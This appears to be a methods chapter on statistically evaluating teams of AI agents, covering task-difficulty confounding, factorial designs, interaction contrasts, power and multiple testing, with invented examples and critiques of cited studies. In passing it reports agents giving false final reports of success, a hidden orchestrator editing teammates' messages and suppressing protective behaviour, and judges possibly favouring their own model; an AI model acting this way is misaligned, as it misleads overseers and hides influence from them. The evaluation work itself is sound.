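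where b reflects the receiving agent's own uncertainty, r is the estimated probability that the sender was wrong, δ0 is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right, and δ1 is its effect if the sender was wrong. The model works out δ0 and δ1 from the text of the exchange. A negative δ1 describes a receiver that notices the mistake and corrects it. Some earlier methods assumed that a sender's error could only raise the receiver's risk.

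For example, suppose b is −2 (an error probability of 12%), δ0 is −0.5 and δ1 is +1.5. The receiver's risk is 13% if the sender has a 30% chance of being wrong, and 29% if the sender has an 80% chance. The model then uses the receiver's risk to calculate the next agent's.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on teams of four small Qwen3 models answering mathematics, medical and general-knowledge questions. They measured how often the method gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong final answer than to a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance. Including the messages raised this figure by an average of about 5 percentage points compared with a method that used only the final agent's text and uncertainty. In teams that worked in sequence, passing the estimated risk from agent to agent raised this figure from 63.1% to 65.5%.

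These gains could help an operator decide which runs to repeat or send to a person. They don't show that the messages caused the errors, and Ganguly and colleagues describe the effects as predictive associations, not causal ones. In the invented example, the odds that the second agent fails are three times as high when the first has failed, even though no message reaches the second agent. If someone fitted this kind of model to that example without information about difficulty, the first agent's mistake would appear to cause the increase. Ganguly and colleagues' model takes the question and the receiver's uncertainty as inputs, so it can account for some of the difficulty, but nobody knows how much.

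### Separating difficulty from influence

The simplest remedy is to pair results by task. The evaluator runs each agent alone on the team's tasks, then applies the team's failure rule to the solo results for each task. This doesn't require knowing which tasks are hard. For the two invented backups, both solo runs will fail on an average of 7.24% of tasks. If the actual team fails on 10% of the same tasks, shared difficulty can't explain the remaining 2.8 points, though the evaluator still has to check whether chance could.

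If a team has two copies of the same agent, each copy needs its own solo runs. Squaring the agent's estimated failure rate on each task overestimates how often both copies fail, because chance differences between the estimates look like differences in task difficulty. With five runs per task, the prediction for the invented agents would average 9.8% instead of 7.2%.

Pairing by task misses causes that depend on when a run happens. If a website goes down for an hour, every member of a team may fail together, while solo runs from different days won't. Alternating solo and team runs in the same period reduces this problem.

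In a factorial experiment, the evaluator can instead add a term for each task to the regression, so that the analysis compares teams on tasks of equal difficulty. Broad categories such as "easy" and "hard" require less data, but they may leave most of the problem unsolved. Suppose the hard tasks in the invented example are of two kinds, and each agent fails on 8% of one and 68% of the other. The average for hard tasks is still 38%, so an evaluator who allows for the two categories still predicts 7.2% joint failure. The true figure is 11.7%, and the difference looks like interaction. As in the genetic study, a single effect that is only partly measured produces a false joint effect.

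A single difficulty score for all agents can also fail because models may struggle with different tasks, as the two weaker models did in Tunctürk and colleagues' study of chemical hazards.

Pairing and difficulty terms won't work if an agent can't do its job alone, as when a coder needs a plan. For such teams, the best control is a second team with the same members, tasks and instructions but no live communication. The coder can receive a plan saved from an earlier run on the same task, but the planner can't respond to its questions or mistakes. Agents that normally discuss their answers can spend the same number of turns reviewing their own work, which keeps the computing time similar. Both teams should receive the same description of their colleagues, because an agent told that others are checking its work may take less care even if it never hears from them.

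Cutting communication shows the total effect of live contact. To test whether a particular kind of mistake spreads, the evaluator can run every task both with a correct message to the receiver and with one containing that mistake, assigning the messages to runs at random. Task difficulty is then the same for both versions, so any difference in the receiver's failure rate beyond chance comes from the message. If the second invented agent ignored these messages, it would fail 20% of the time with either version, and the gap between 36% and 16% in the ordinary records would come entirely from differences in task difficulty.

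## What factorial experiments on agents have found

If each change to a team had the same effect regardless of the other agents, evaluators could test changes one at a time. For a team with five roles and two possible models per role, they would run 6 teams instead of 32. A few recent experiments ran every combination, so we can check how much this shortcut would miss.

### Two ways to measure one interaction

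Suppose the planner and coder are joined by a reviewer, which can also be a standard or a cheaper model. These failure rates are invented:

| | Standard reviewer | Cheaper reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard planner and coder** | 2% | 10% |
| **Cheaper planner only** | 6% | 20% |
| **Cheaper coder only** | 8% | 24% |
| **Cheaper planner and coder** | 18% | 30% |

With the standard reviewer, the four rates are unchanged, so the contrast for planner and coder is still 6 points. With the cheaper reviewer, it is 30 − 20 − 24 + 10 = −4 points. Reference coding measures every effect from one reference team, here the team with three standard models, and gives an interaction of 6 points. Averaged coding takes the mean of the contrast over all backgrounds (the possible combinations of the other agents) and gives 1 point.

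Both answers are correct. An operator who wants to replace the planner and coder in the standard team needs the first one. The average of 1 point describes neither reviewer, but it is more useful to someone who wants to know how planners and coders usually combine. Poelwijk and colleagues show that the different definitions of epistasis are versions of a single mathematical transform, and suggest that the averaged version may be the most informative description of a whole system. Averaging also uses all eight cells here instead of four, which makes the standard error about 30% smaller if the cells are equally variable and have the same number of runs.

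The planner and coder's contrast changes by −10 points when the reviewer changes. This is the three-way interaction:

p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + p100 + p010 + p001 − p000

where the three digits stand for the planner, coder and reviewer, and 1 marks a cheaper model. Starting from the standard team, the three single effects and the three pairwise contrasts predict a failure rate of 40% for the team with three cheaper models. It fails in 30% of runs, 10 points less.

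Geneticists extend the definition in the same way to any number of changes. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* covers every combination of mutations at 13 positions, and defines each order of interaction as how much the order below it changes when one more mutation is added. The full set of interactions contains the same information as the original measurements. The basic transform from measurements to interactions assumes two options at each position, but *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* generalises it to datasets of other shapes, such as data from a team with three possible models in each role.

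### Five components of one agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) has the most complete published table of results, but its experiment varied parts of a single agent, so it can't show how agents affect one another. The five parts were instructions to plan, a search tool, a structured memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one source. Liu scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

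A statistical model with only the five main effects explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding the ten pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7% but made predictions worse. Liu tested this by predicting each combination's score from the other 31. The cross-validated fit (1 is perfect) was 0.872 with main effects alone and 0.748 with the pairwise terms. The larger model had 16 parameters for 32 scores, so it fitted a good deal of noise.

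Liu concludes from this that developers can assess each component independently. But in the same paper, some components changed from harmful to helpful when other components were present. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent with only the search tool by 0.068, but raised the score of an agent that also had planning and reflection by 0.094.

These findings are compatible because the search tool accounts for 86% of the variance in the published scores. Agents with it scored 0.204 on average, compared with 0.043 for agents without it. Among the 16 agents that had the tool, the other four main effects explain only 37% of the variance, and interactions and noise make up the rest. The tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges, so some of the agents without it may have reached the answer but had no proper way to submit it.

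No developer would build a search agent that can't search or submit answers, so the 37% is more relevant to design than the 91.6%. The comparison also shows that the share of variance due to interactions depends on which options the experimenter includes, since adding one that almost always ruins the result will make nearly any system look additive.

#### Choosing components from their single effects

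Whether choosing components by their single effects produces a good agent depends on how we measure those effects. When each component was added alone to an agent with none, the tool, memory, structured reasoning and reflection raised the score, and planning lowered it. If the four gains added up, an agent with all four helpful components would score 0.367, but it scored 0.213. The best agent had only the tool and scored 0.284.

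Starting from the agent with the tool, every single addition lowered the score, so the developer would stop at the best agent. Averaged effects also work well. Only the tool, structured reasoning and reflection helped on average, and the agent with those three scored 0.271. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, keeping the components that helped on average gives an accuracy of 42%, compared with 43% for the best combination and 24% for all five. But Liu had to run all the combinations to calculate those averages, so they don't support testing components one at a time from an arbitrary starting point. (A well-chosen subset of the combinations can also estimate them.)

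On GSM8K, starting with the tool and adding one component at a time could reach the best combination. Accuracy was 22% with the tool alone, 33% with reflection added, and 43% with structured reasoning added too. Liu says this method would fail because adding any one component to the tool would lower accuracy, but the paper's own results contradict this.

#### The three-way interaction

The largest interaction Liu found on HotpotQA involves the tool, structured reasoning and reflection:

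| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither of the other two** | 0.047 | 0.284 |
| **Structured reasoning** | 0.099 | 0.217 |
| **Reflection** | 0.050 | 0.212 |
| **Both** | 0.054 | 0.271 |

The contrast between structured reasoning and reflection is −0.048 without the tool and +0.126 with it. The three-way interaction is the difference between these two values, which is 0.174 using the rounded scores and 0.175 in the paper. Liu's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, so the true value could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Liu also singled out the largest of 26 possible interactions, which probably exaggerates the estimate, and the interval doesn't account for this.

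Changing the coding also shrinks the interaction. It is 0.174 for agents without planning or memory, but 0.098 when averaged over the four combinations of those two components. In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, the interaction measured from the agent with no components is −0.054.

Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds. Averaged over those seeds, the four scores with the tool are 0.233, 0.215, 0.193 and 0.220, and the contrast falls from 0.126 to 0.045. The sign change for structured reasoning also looks doubtful, because it depends on a score of 0.254 for the agent with every component except memory, and that agent averaged only 0.170 over the ten seeds. The single-seed table is therefore weaker evidence of interactions in this agent than it first appears, though it is also too noisy to rule out large ones.

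Even in the single-seed results, the favourable interaction between structured reasoning and reflection didn't produce a better agent. The two lowered the score less together than separately, but an agent with only the tool still scored higher.

### Swapping models between agents

*EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) varied the model used for each agent in a system that proposes research combining two NASA datasets. A filter agent selects promising pairs of datasets, a generator writes a hypothesis for each pair, and a judge scores the hypothesis. Each role used either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a 2×2×2 design. The four combinations of filter and generator produced 40 hypotheses each. Both judges scored all 160 hypotheses twice, once with descriptions of the datasets and once without, for 640 judgments on scales from 1 to 5.

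The choice of judge explained 25.1% of the variance in importance scores, while the filter and generator together explained 0.34%. The GPT judge gave scores about 0.6 points higher than the Claude judge did. For tractability scores, whether the judge saw the dataset descriptions explained the most variance (15.8%), and the choice of judge explained 4.6%.

The judge scores the hypotheses but doesn't change them, so its large effect is on measurement. Replacing the judge can make a team appear to improve even if its hypotheses are no better. Only the filter and generator affect what the team produces, and swapping their models made almost no difference to the average scores.

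Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the filter's and generator's models don't bias the scores, but main effects can't establish this. Suppose each judge added half a point to every hypothesis written by its own model. GPT's and Claude's hypotheses would then have the same average score across the two judges, so the generator's main effect would be zero and the bias would appear only as an interaction between generator and judge. The paper used one-way analyses of variance, which examine one factor at a time, and reported no interaction sizes. It does report that the two judges' importance scores differed by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points whichever models filled the other roles. If that range is accurate, each judge could have favoured its own model's hypotheses by no more than about 0.1 points on average.

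A small interaction in these 1-to-5 scores could also come from how the judges use the scale, because the step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 4 to 5.

#### The 27 assignments in *TeamBench*

*TeamBench* is a benchmark that gives a planner, an executor and a verifier separate permissions. Kim and colleagues used it to test every assignment of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles. Each of the 27 teams completed 75 runs (25 tasks with three seeds each), and failure rates ranged from 73.3% to 89.3%.

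Four of the teams form a 2×2 table in which Haiku is always the verifier:

| | Haiku executor | Gemini executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku planner** | 77.3% (58 of 75) | 81.3% (61 of 75) |
| **Gemini planner** | 73.3% (55 of 75) | 89.3% (67 of 75) |

With the all-Haiku team as the baseline, the interaction in failure rates is 89.3 − 73.3 − 81.3 + 77.3 = 12 points. Its standard error is 9.1 points by the formula for independent runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about −6 to 30 points. On the log scale, multiplying the ratios gives a predicted failure rate of 77.1% for the team with a Gemini planner and executor. The observed rate of 89.3% is 1.16 times that, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.45.

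The choice between adding differences and multiplying ratios matters far less here than sampling error. The two predictions differ by only 0.2 points, because each single swap changes the failure rate by just 4 points from a starting rate of 77%.

The table also contains an apparent reversal, in which the Gemini planner does better than the Haiku planner when paired with a Haiku executor but worse when paired with a Gemini one. If the rates were exact, no change of scale could remove this interaction. But neither difference is statistically significant. These four teams also include the best and worst of the 27, so their contrast is probably larger than most.

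Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of the 27 teams changed greatly between seeds, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.28. They therefore focused on the average for each model in each role, which combines nine teams and 675 runs. Teams with a Haiku executor succeeded about 3 percentage points more often than teams with another executor, while the choice of planner made no clear difference. Averaging is a sensible way to report these data, but it can't show whether interactions were absent or hidden by noise.

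### A hidden orchestrator and strict instructions

Factors in a team experiment can also be rules or structures. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, crossed three team structures with two prompts. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator edited messages that the other agents received as updates to team policy. The agents got either a basic prompt or one with long ethical instructions, including a ban on sexually explicit content.

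In the main scenario, the agents played housemates under pressure from an automated system, which eventually ordered them to expel someone into freezing weather. Fukui ran each of the six cells 25 times and analysed four outcomes, all based on keywords or on how often agents used a channel the others couldn't see.

| Outcome | What raises the score | F for interaction | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation Index | Private monologue, protective language, less sexual content | 0.58 | 0.562 |
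| Collective Pathology Index | Private monologue, sexual content, less protective language | 6.37 | 0.002 |
| Deliberation Depth | Phrases that express conditions, alternatives or doubt | 1.95 | 0.146 |
| Other-Recognition Index | References to other agents by name | 0.89 | 0.413 |

Of the four outcomes tested, only the Collective Pathology Index shows a clear interaction, which remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The interaction accounts for about 8% of the variation left after setting aside the two main effects (partial η² = 0.081). With a hidden orchestrator, the index averaged 1.94 under the basic prompt and 1.08 under the ethical instructions. The main effect of the instructions was almost zero (F = 0.04), so the index must have risen under the ethical instructions by about 0.4 on average in the other two kinds of team. An evaluator who looked only at the main effect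 would conclude that the instructions made no difference to this outcome.

The interaction is harder to interpret. The ethical instructions directly forbid some of the content that raises the index, so they could lower it most where the agents had produced the most such content. Fukui found that the main effect of team structure remained after adjusting for sexual content, but did not report the same check for the interaction. The index is also a sum of standardised scores, with zero as the average of all the runs. Because scores can be negative, we cannot take their logarithms or calculate a ratio version of the interaction to compare with the additive one.

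The paper's main text correctly reports no interaction effect on the Dissociation Index (F = 0.58). Its summary of planned tests mistakenly lists the interaction hypothesis as supported, citing F = 13.98, which is the value for the main effect of team structure.

A separate experiment came closer to measuring failure by having teams with the same structures and instructions review a software specification that contained three planted errors. All 125 teams found at least one, so this measure couldn't reveal an interaction. Most cells had only 20 runs, too few to rule out failure rates of up to about 14%. A harder task would be more informative than more runs of this one.

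### Mixed and uniform teams

*Collective Emergent Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that used one model with teams that mixed two. Each of three agents received part of the evidence needed to answer a question. They answered separately, read one another's responses and revised their own twice, then voted. As a control, the same agents revised their answers without communicating. The outcome was the gain from communication, the team's F1 score minus the control's.

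For each pair of models, A and B, the experiment tested every possible mix in a team of three (AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB), so we can calculate interactions in both codings. The models took turns holding each piece of evidence. The table shows the results for MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. A and B are the first and second model in each row, and gains and contrasts are in F1 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

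| Models | AAA | AAB | ABB | BBB | Contrast if the third agent is A | Contrast if the third agent is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 1.5 | −7.1 | −7.2 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | −2.5 | +7.0 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −6.7 | +6.5 | −0.1 |

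The interaction contrast is the effect of replacing two A agents with B, minus twice the effect of replacing one. If the third agent is also A, it equals ABB − 2 × AAB + AAA. For Qwen and Gemini, the interaction is −6.7 points starting from the uniform Qwen team and +6.5 starting from the uniform Gemini team, so the average is almost zero. But the standard errors of the differences between teams are around 3 points, and each contrast combines more than one difference, so chance could easily explain both values.

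Mistral and Haiku are the only pair with a consistent interaction, with an average contrast of −7.1 points. Because the outcome is a gain, a negative contrast means that mixed teams gained more than the weighted average of the uniform teams. For example, a team of two Mistral agents and one Haiku agent gained 12.5 points, compared with a weighted average of 5.3 for the two uniform teams. Based on the published confidence intervals, the standard error of the average contrast is at most about 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

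The apparent benefit of mixing Mistral with Haiku could be due to a change of provider. The uniform Mistral teams came from earlier runs on one cloud provider, while the new mixed teams used Mistral through a different provider at a different numerical precision. The other two pairs had no such change, and their average contrasts are close to zero. The reused records also contained mismatched context for 69 of the 100 questions. Wang and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory.

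On the second benchmark, 2Wiki, uniform Mistral teams gained 37.0 points and uniform Haiku teams gained 97.7. The mixed teams gained 66.2 and 86.2, which is on average about 9 points more than an additive mixture predicts, but both gained less than the uniform Haiku team. If a mixed team has to beat both uniform teams to count as a benefit, mixing helped on MuSiQue but not on 2Wiki. All the DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra teams gained the maximum of 100 points on 2Wiki, so no interaction could appear.

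Unlike a failure rate, a gain can be zero or negative, so these contrasts also have no general log version.

### When a small share of the variance matters

One disastrous combination adds little to the total variance, even when single effects badly mispredict it.

Suppose a team has five roles, each filled by either a standard or a cheaper model. With standard models in every role, the team fails in 2% of runs. Using the cheaper model as the executor adds 20 percentage points to the failure rate, and using it in any other role adds 4, so a team with five cheaper models is predicted to fail in 38% of runs. That team instead fails in 58%, while all the others fail exactly as often as predicted. Main effects still explain 93% of the variance in failure rates across the 32 teams, slightly more than in Liu's experiment.

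The exception looks small partly because the total variance includes large, well-known differences, such as the effect of a weak executor. But the team with five cheaper models is the cheapest, so an operator who wants to save money may use it for most of the work. Over 10,000 runs, the operator can expect 2,000 more failures than the single effects predicted. A better summary of the risk would weight each team by how often people will use it and how much its failures cost.

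Fitting a statistical model with only main effects to all 32 teams doesn't solve the problem either. It predicts a failure rate of about 42% for the cheapest team, because it spreads part of the excess over the five main effects. As a result, it slightly overestimates how much each cheaper AI model raises the failure rate and still underestimates the worst team's failure rate by 16 points.

Cross-validation can also favour the simpler model here, because the other 31 teams show no sign of the exception. It measures whether interaction terms improve predictions on average, so one combination could still fail severely despite Liu's fall from 0.872 to 0.748. Evaluators should also report the largest gap between a team's actual failure rate and the rate predicted from single effects. They then need to run that team again, because the largest of 32 gaps will often be partly luck.

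## How many runs it takes to detect an interaction

Rerunning a surprising team provides little evidence if the study is too small. Power is the probability that a study detects a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold gives a significant estimate 80% of the time.

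By this standard, the agent experiments published so far can detect only very large interactions. With 75 runs per team, *TeamBench* could reliably detect only contrasts of about 25 points or more. Detecting its 12-point contrast would take about 340 runs per team.

### Why interactions need more runs than main effects

Suppose an evaluator divides N runs equally among the four teams of a 2×2 design, and the outcome has the same standard deviation σ in every team. A main effect compares one half of the runs with the other half, so its standard error is

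√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction contrast combines four cells with only N/4 runs each:

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times as many runs, and one half as large needs 16 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) made the 16-fold figure well known. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. If the interaction is significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only an overestimate can reach significance.

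The doubling is arithmetic, but the assumption that interactions are half the size of main effects is a judgement about typical research. That assumption holds, for example, when a treatment adds 15 points in one group and 25 in another. In a follow-up, Gelman (2023) notes that if the treatment adds nothing in one group and 40 points in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no more runs to detect than the main effect does.

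The planner and coder are in between, with main effects of 7 and 9 points and a contrast of 6. Detecting the planner's main effect with 80% power takes about 120 runs per cell, the coder's about 70 and the contrast about 650. An evaluator who used 120 runs per cell would have a 22% chance of detecting the contrast, and the significant estimates would average about 13 points instead of the true 6.

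Follow-up studies often have this problem. One experiment might show that a cheaper planner causes failures, and the next might test whether a better reviewer prevents them. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if the first study had 80% power, a second with the same number of subjects per cell has only 51% power, even if the added factor removes the effect completely. If the factor removes only 70% of the effect, the second study needs four times as many subjects per cell. After a first study with 100 people across two cells, the follow-up would then need 800 people across four.

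The pattern that most worries people about teams of safe agents, where downgrades that are harmless alone cause failures together, is much easier to detect. If each downgrade alone leaves the failure rate at 2% and both together raise it to 18%, the contrast is 16 points, and roughly 60 runs per cell are enough to detect it. Showing that each downgrade is harmless alone takes far more runs.

### Runs needed on each scale

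The number of runs also depends on the null model. With equal cells, the number per cell is

n = 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared (before rounding), δ is the interaction contrast on the chosen scale, and V adds up the variance of a single run in each of the four cells on that scale. On the rate scale, a run's variance is p(1 − p). For other scales, we multiply this by the squared slope of the transform. The slope of log p is 1/p, for example, so the variance becomes (1 − p)/p.

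| Null model | Scale | Variance in each cell | V | δ | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences add | p | p(1 − p) | 0.297 | 0.060 | 650 |
| Independent causes combine | log(1 − p) | p/(1 − p) | 0.391 | −0.073 | 570 |
| Ratios multiply | log p | (1 − p)/p | 80.7 | −0.288 | 7,650 |
| Log-odds add | log[p/(1 − p)] | 1/[p(1 − p)] | 89.1 | −0.214 | 15,200 |

These figures assume independent runs and the failure rates of 2%, 6%, 8% and 18%. The log scale requires so many runs mainly because the standard team fails only 2% of the time, and a few failures more or less change the logarithm of such a low rate a lot. That team accounts for 49 of the 80.7 units of variance.

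The first two of the four numbers are for tests that look for a failure rate above a prediction of about 12%, and the other two are for tests that look for a failure rate below predictions of 24.0% and 21.4%. With 650 runs per cell, the evaluator has an 80% chance of finding that the two cheap agents are worse than the additive prediction but only a 13% chance of finding that they are better than the multiplicative one. The evaluator is therefore most likely to report that differences in failure rate don't add but ratios do multiply, although the conclusion about ratios would reflect only a lack of power.

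The best way to divide the runs also depends on the scale. The standard error is smallest when each cell's share of the runs is proportional to the square root of its variance. On the rate scale, the team with two cheaper models should get 37% of the runs and the standard team 14%. On the log scale, those shares are 13% and 42%. Compared with equal cells, this division needs about 10% fewer runs on the rate scale and 16% fewer on the log scale for the same standard error.

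### When failures are rare

On the log scale, the variance of a cell's estimated failure rate is close to one divided by its expected number of failures, so precision depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. The standard team would fail about 13 times in 650 runs (2%), which is enough to estimate its failure rate to within a factor of about 1.7 either way. If it failed in 0.2% of runs, the same precision would take 6,500 runs.

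The usual confidence interval is unreliable when a cell has only a few failures. For 2 failures in 100 runs, it extends from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a failure rate can't be negative. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution instead. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which 2 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which 2 or more failures would have that probability. For 2 failures in 100 runs, the exact interval is 0.2% to 7.0%.

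When a team never fails, only the upper limit is informative. If its true failure rate is p, it succeeds in all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

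Small samples weaken many claims that agents are safe alone. If three agents each succeed in 100 solo runs, and a team of them fails whenever any member does, we can predict the team's failure rate by grouping the solo runs into 100 sets of three, one run from each agent, and treating each set as a run of an independent chain. A chain with no failures in 100 sets could still fail 3% of the time. If the real team then fails in 5 of 100 runs, Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without a normal approximation, gives p = 0.06, just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level.

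More solo runs make an interaction easier to detect. If each agent completed 1,000 solo runs without a failure, even two failures in 100 team runs would be significant (p = 0.008). Solo runs are usually cheaper than team runs, so adding them is often the cheapest way to improve the study.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The calculations so far treat every run as independent. An evaluator who needs 650 runs might collect them by running 65 tasks ten times each, but ten runs of one task mostly repeat the same information about how hard it is. For equal numbers of runs per task, the variance of the average failure rate rises by the design effect:

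1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. For the invented agents that fail on 2% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones, ρ is 0.20. The design effect is then 2.8, so the 650 runs are worth about 232 independent ones. Running each task 100 times would raise this only to 313, and no number of repeats could raise it above 325. Only more tasks can.

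*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates clustered standard errors directly from the scores, without estimating ρ. In a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. In another reading benchmark, the ratio was only 1.10. When each question is answered several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question before calculating the standard error across questions, because pooling all the answers treats them as independent.

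Pairing works in the evaluator's favour. If two models attempt the same questions, some of the difference in difficulty cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Miller gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The sample-size formula for two models extends to the four teams of a factorial design:

number of tasks = 7.85 × (ω² + S/K) ÷ δ²

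Here ω² is the variance of the true contrast across tasks, K is the number of times each team runs each task, and S is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks for each team and then summed over the four teams. Suppose the true contrast has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks (ω² = 0.04) and S is 0.24. To detect an average contrast of 6 points, the evaluator needs about 610 tasks if each team runs each task once, or 190 if each team runs each task five times. With fewer than 87 tasks, no number of repeats is enough.

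Miller advises against setting a model's sampling temperature to zero to remove variation between runs, unless the model will actually run at that temperature. This setting makes the model's answers nearly deterministic, but it can change the average score. It can also turn variation between runs into variation between questions, and repeating the runs reduces only the former.

Evaluators often skip these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the size it should be, a study needs four times as many runs as its planners thought. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates paired and clustered comparisons. Evaluators can test their analysis by running many fake experiments in which the "standard" and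 "cheaper" models are the same model. If many more than 5% of these experiments give a significant contrast, the standard errors are too small.

#### One prompt, 190 participants

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had this problem with interactions in *Expressing Social Emotions*. They asked six language models to answer as an American, a Mexican or a Chilean and to rate how strongly they would express various emotions in four situations. They ran each prompt 190 times and counted each run as a separate participant, to match a study of about 200 people per country.

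An analysis of variance for one of the models gave an F statistic of 167,746 for the interaction between emotion (pleasant or unpleasant) and situation (good or bad). Every other interaction was also significant, including one that explained less than 0.05% of the variation. F divides by the variation within cells, which was tiny because the model gave almost the same answer each time.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognised that their repeats were not independent participants and switched to a test based on ranks, but that test also assumes independent observations. The repeats measure the model's answers to these particular prompts precisely, but a claim about how it treats good and bad situations in general rests on a sample of four situations.

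The number 190 has little justification either. It came from drawing pairs of samples from the same 300 answers to one prompt and looking for the sample size at which none of 20 pairs differed significantly. Since both samples came from the same answers, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at any size, so chance largely determined which size passed.

#### Eight groups of tasks

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) handled a similar problem more carefully. The study changed the software through which agents use tools. One change, which let agents check whether an action had worked, reduced false final reports by 35 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benefit seems to depend on the model, which would be an interaction.

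The experiments produced 2,385 rows of results, but only eight clusters of tasks contributed to the interaction analysis. Wang therefore rightly used that analysis to interpret the main findings and did not present it as confirmed. If the contrast varied between tasks by 20 points, as in the earlier example, a study with eight tasks could not reliably detect an average contrast below about 20 points, no matter how many times it ran each task. A permutation test that reverses the signs of the eight task-level differences can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, even if all eight have the same sign.

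### Searching many pairs

A team of k agents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 agents have 10 pairs, 10 have 45 and 20 have 190. If an evaluator tests 45 pairs at the 5% level and none of them interacts, about two will look significant by chance. Rohrer and Arslan point out that an experiment may have only one plausible main effect but many interactions to try, which gives researchers more chances to find a false positive.

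The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 45 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0011. To keep 80% power for each pair, the evaluator needs only 2.1 times as many runs as without the correction, or about 1,390 per cell instead of 650. For 190 pairs, the evaluator needs 2.6 times as many.

Holm's method gives the same protection and never reports fewer findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/45, and reports every result up to that rank. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02, and the rest are too large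 to pass under either method, Holm's method reports one pair and Benjamini–Hochberg reports four.

Wang used Holm's method for the seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for results on individual models. Evaluators could similarly use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose pairs for further testing and Holm's method before telling an operator that a pair is dangerous.

The design of the experiment affects the number of runs more than the choice of correction does. Separate 2×2 experiments on all 45 pairs would take about 250,000 runs at 1,390 per cell. If the evaluator varies all ten agents at once, every run contributes to all 45 contrasts, and about 5,600 runs give each contrast the same precision if the variance is the same. However, each contrast is then averaged over the other eight agents' models, and the variance will usually be larger because teams with several cheap models fail more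 often.

### Running only some of the combinations

If each of ten agents can use either of two models, there are 1,024 possible teams. A fractional factorial design tests only a subset of them, and 128 well-chosen teams are enough to estimate all the main effects and all 45 pairwise interactions separately. With the same total number of runs and the same variance, each estimate is as precise as it would be with all 1,024 teams. The smaller design therefore saves the work of assembling teams but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

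It also confounds some effects, which means that the data can't tell them apart. The planner, coder and reviewer in the earlier eight-team example show how. Suppose the evaluator runs only the four teams with an odd number of cheaper models:

| Cheaper models | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Planner | 6% |
| Coder | 8% |
| Reviewer | 10% |
| All three | 30% |

From these four teams, the planner's effect seems to be 9 points, which is the average of 6% and 30% minus the average of 8% and 10%. From all eight teams, it is 7.5 points. The extra 1.5 points are half the average interaction contrast between coder and reviewer, which is 3 points. No analysis of the four teams could separate the planner's effect from this interaction, because the planner is cheaper exactly when the coder and reviewer are both standard or both cheaper.

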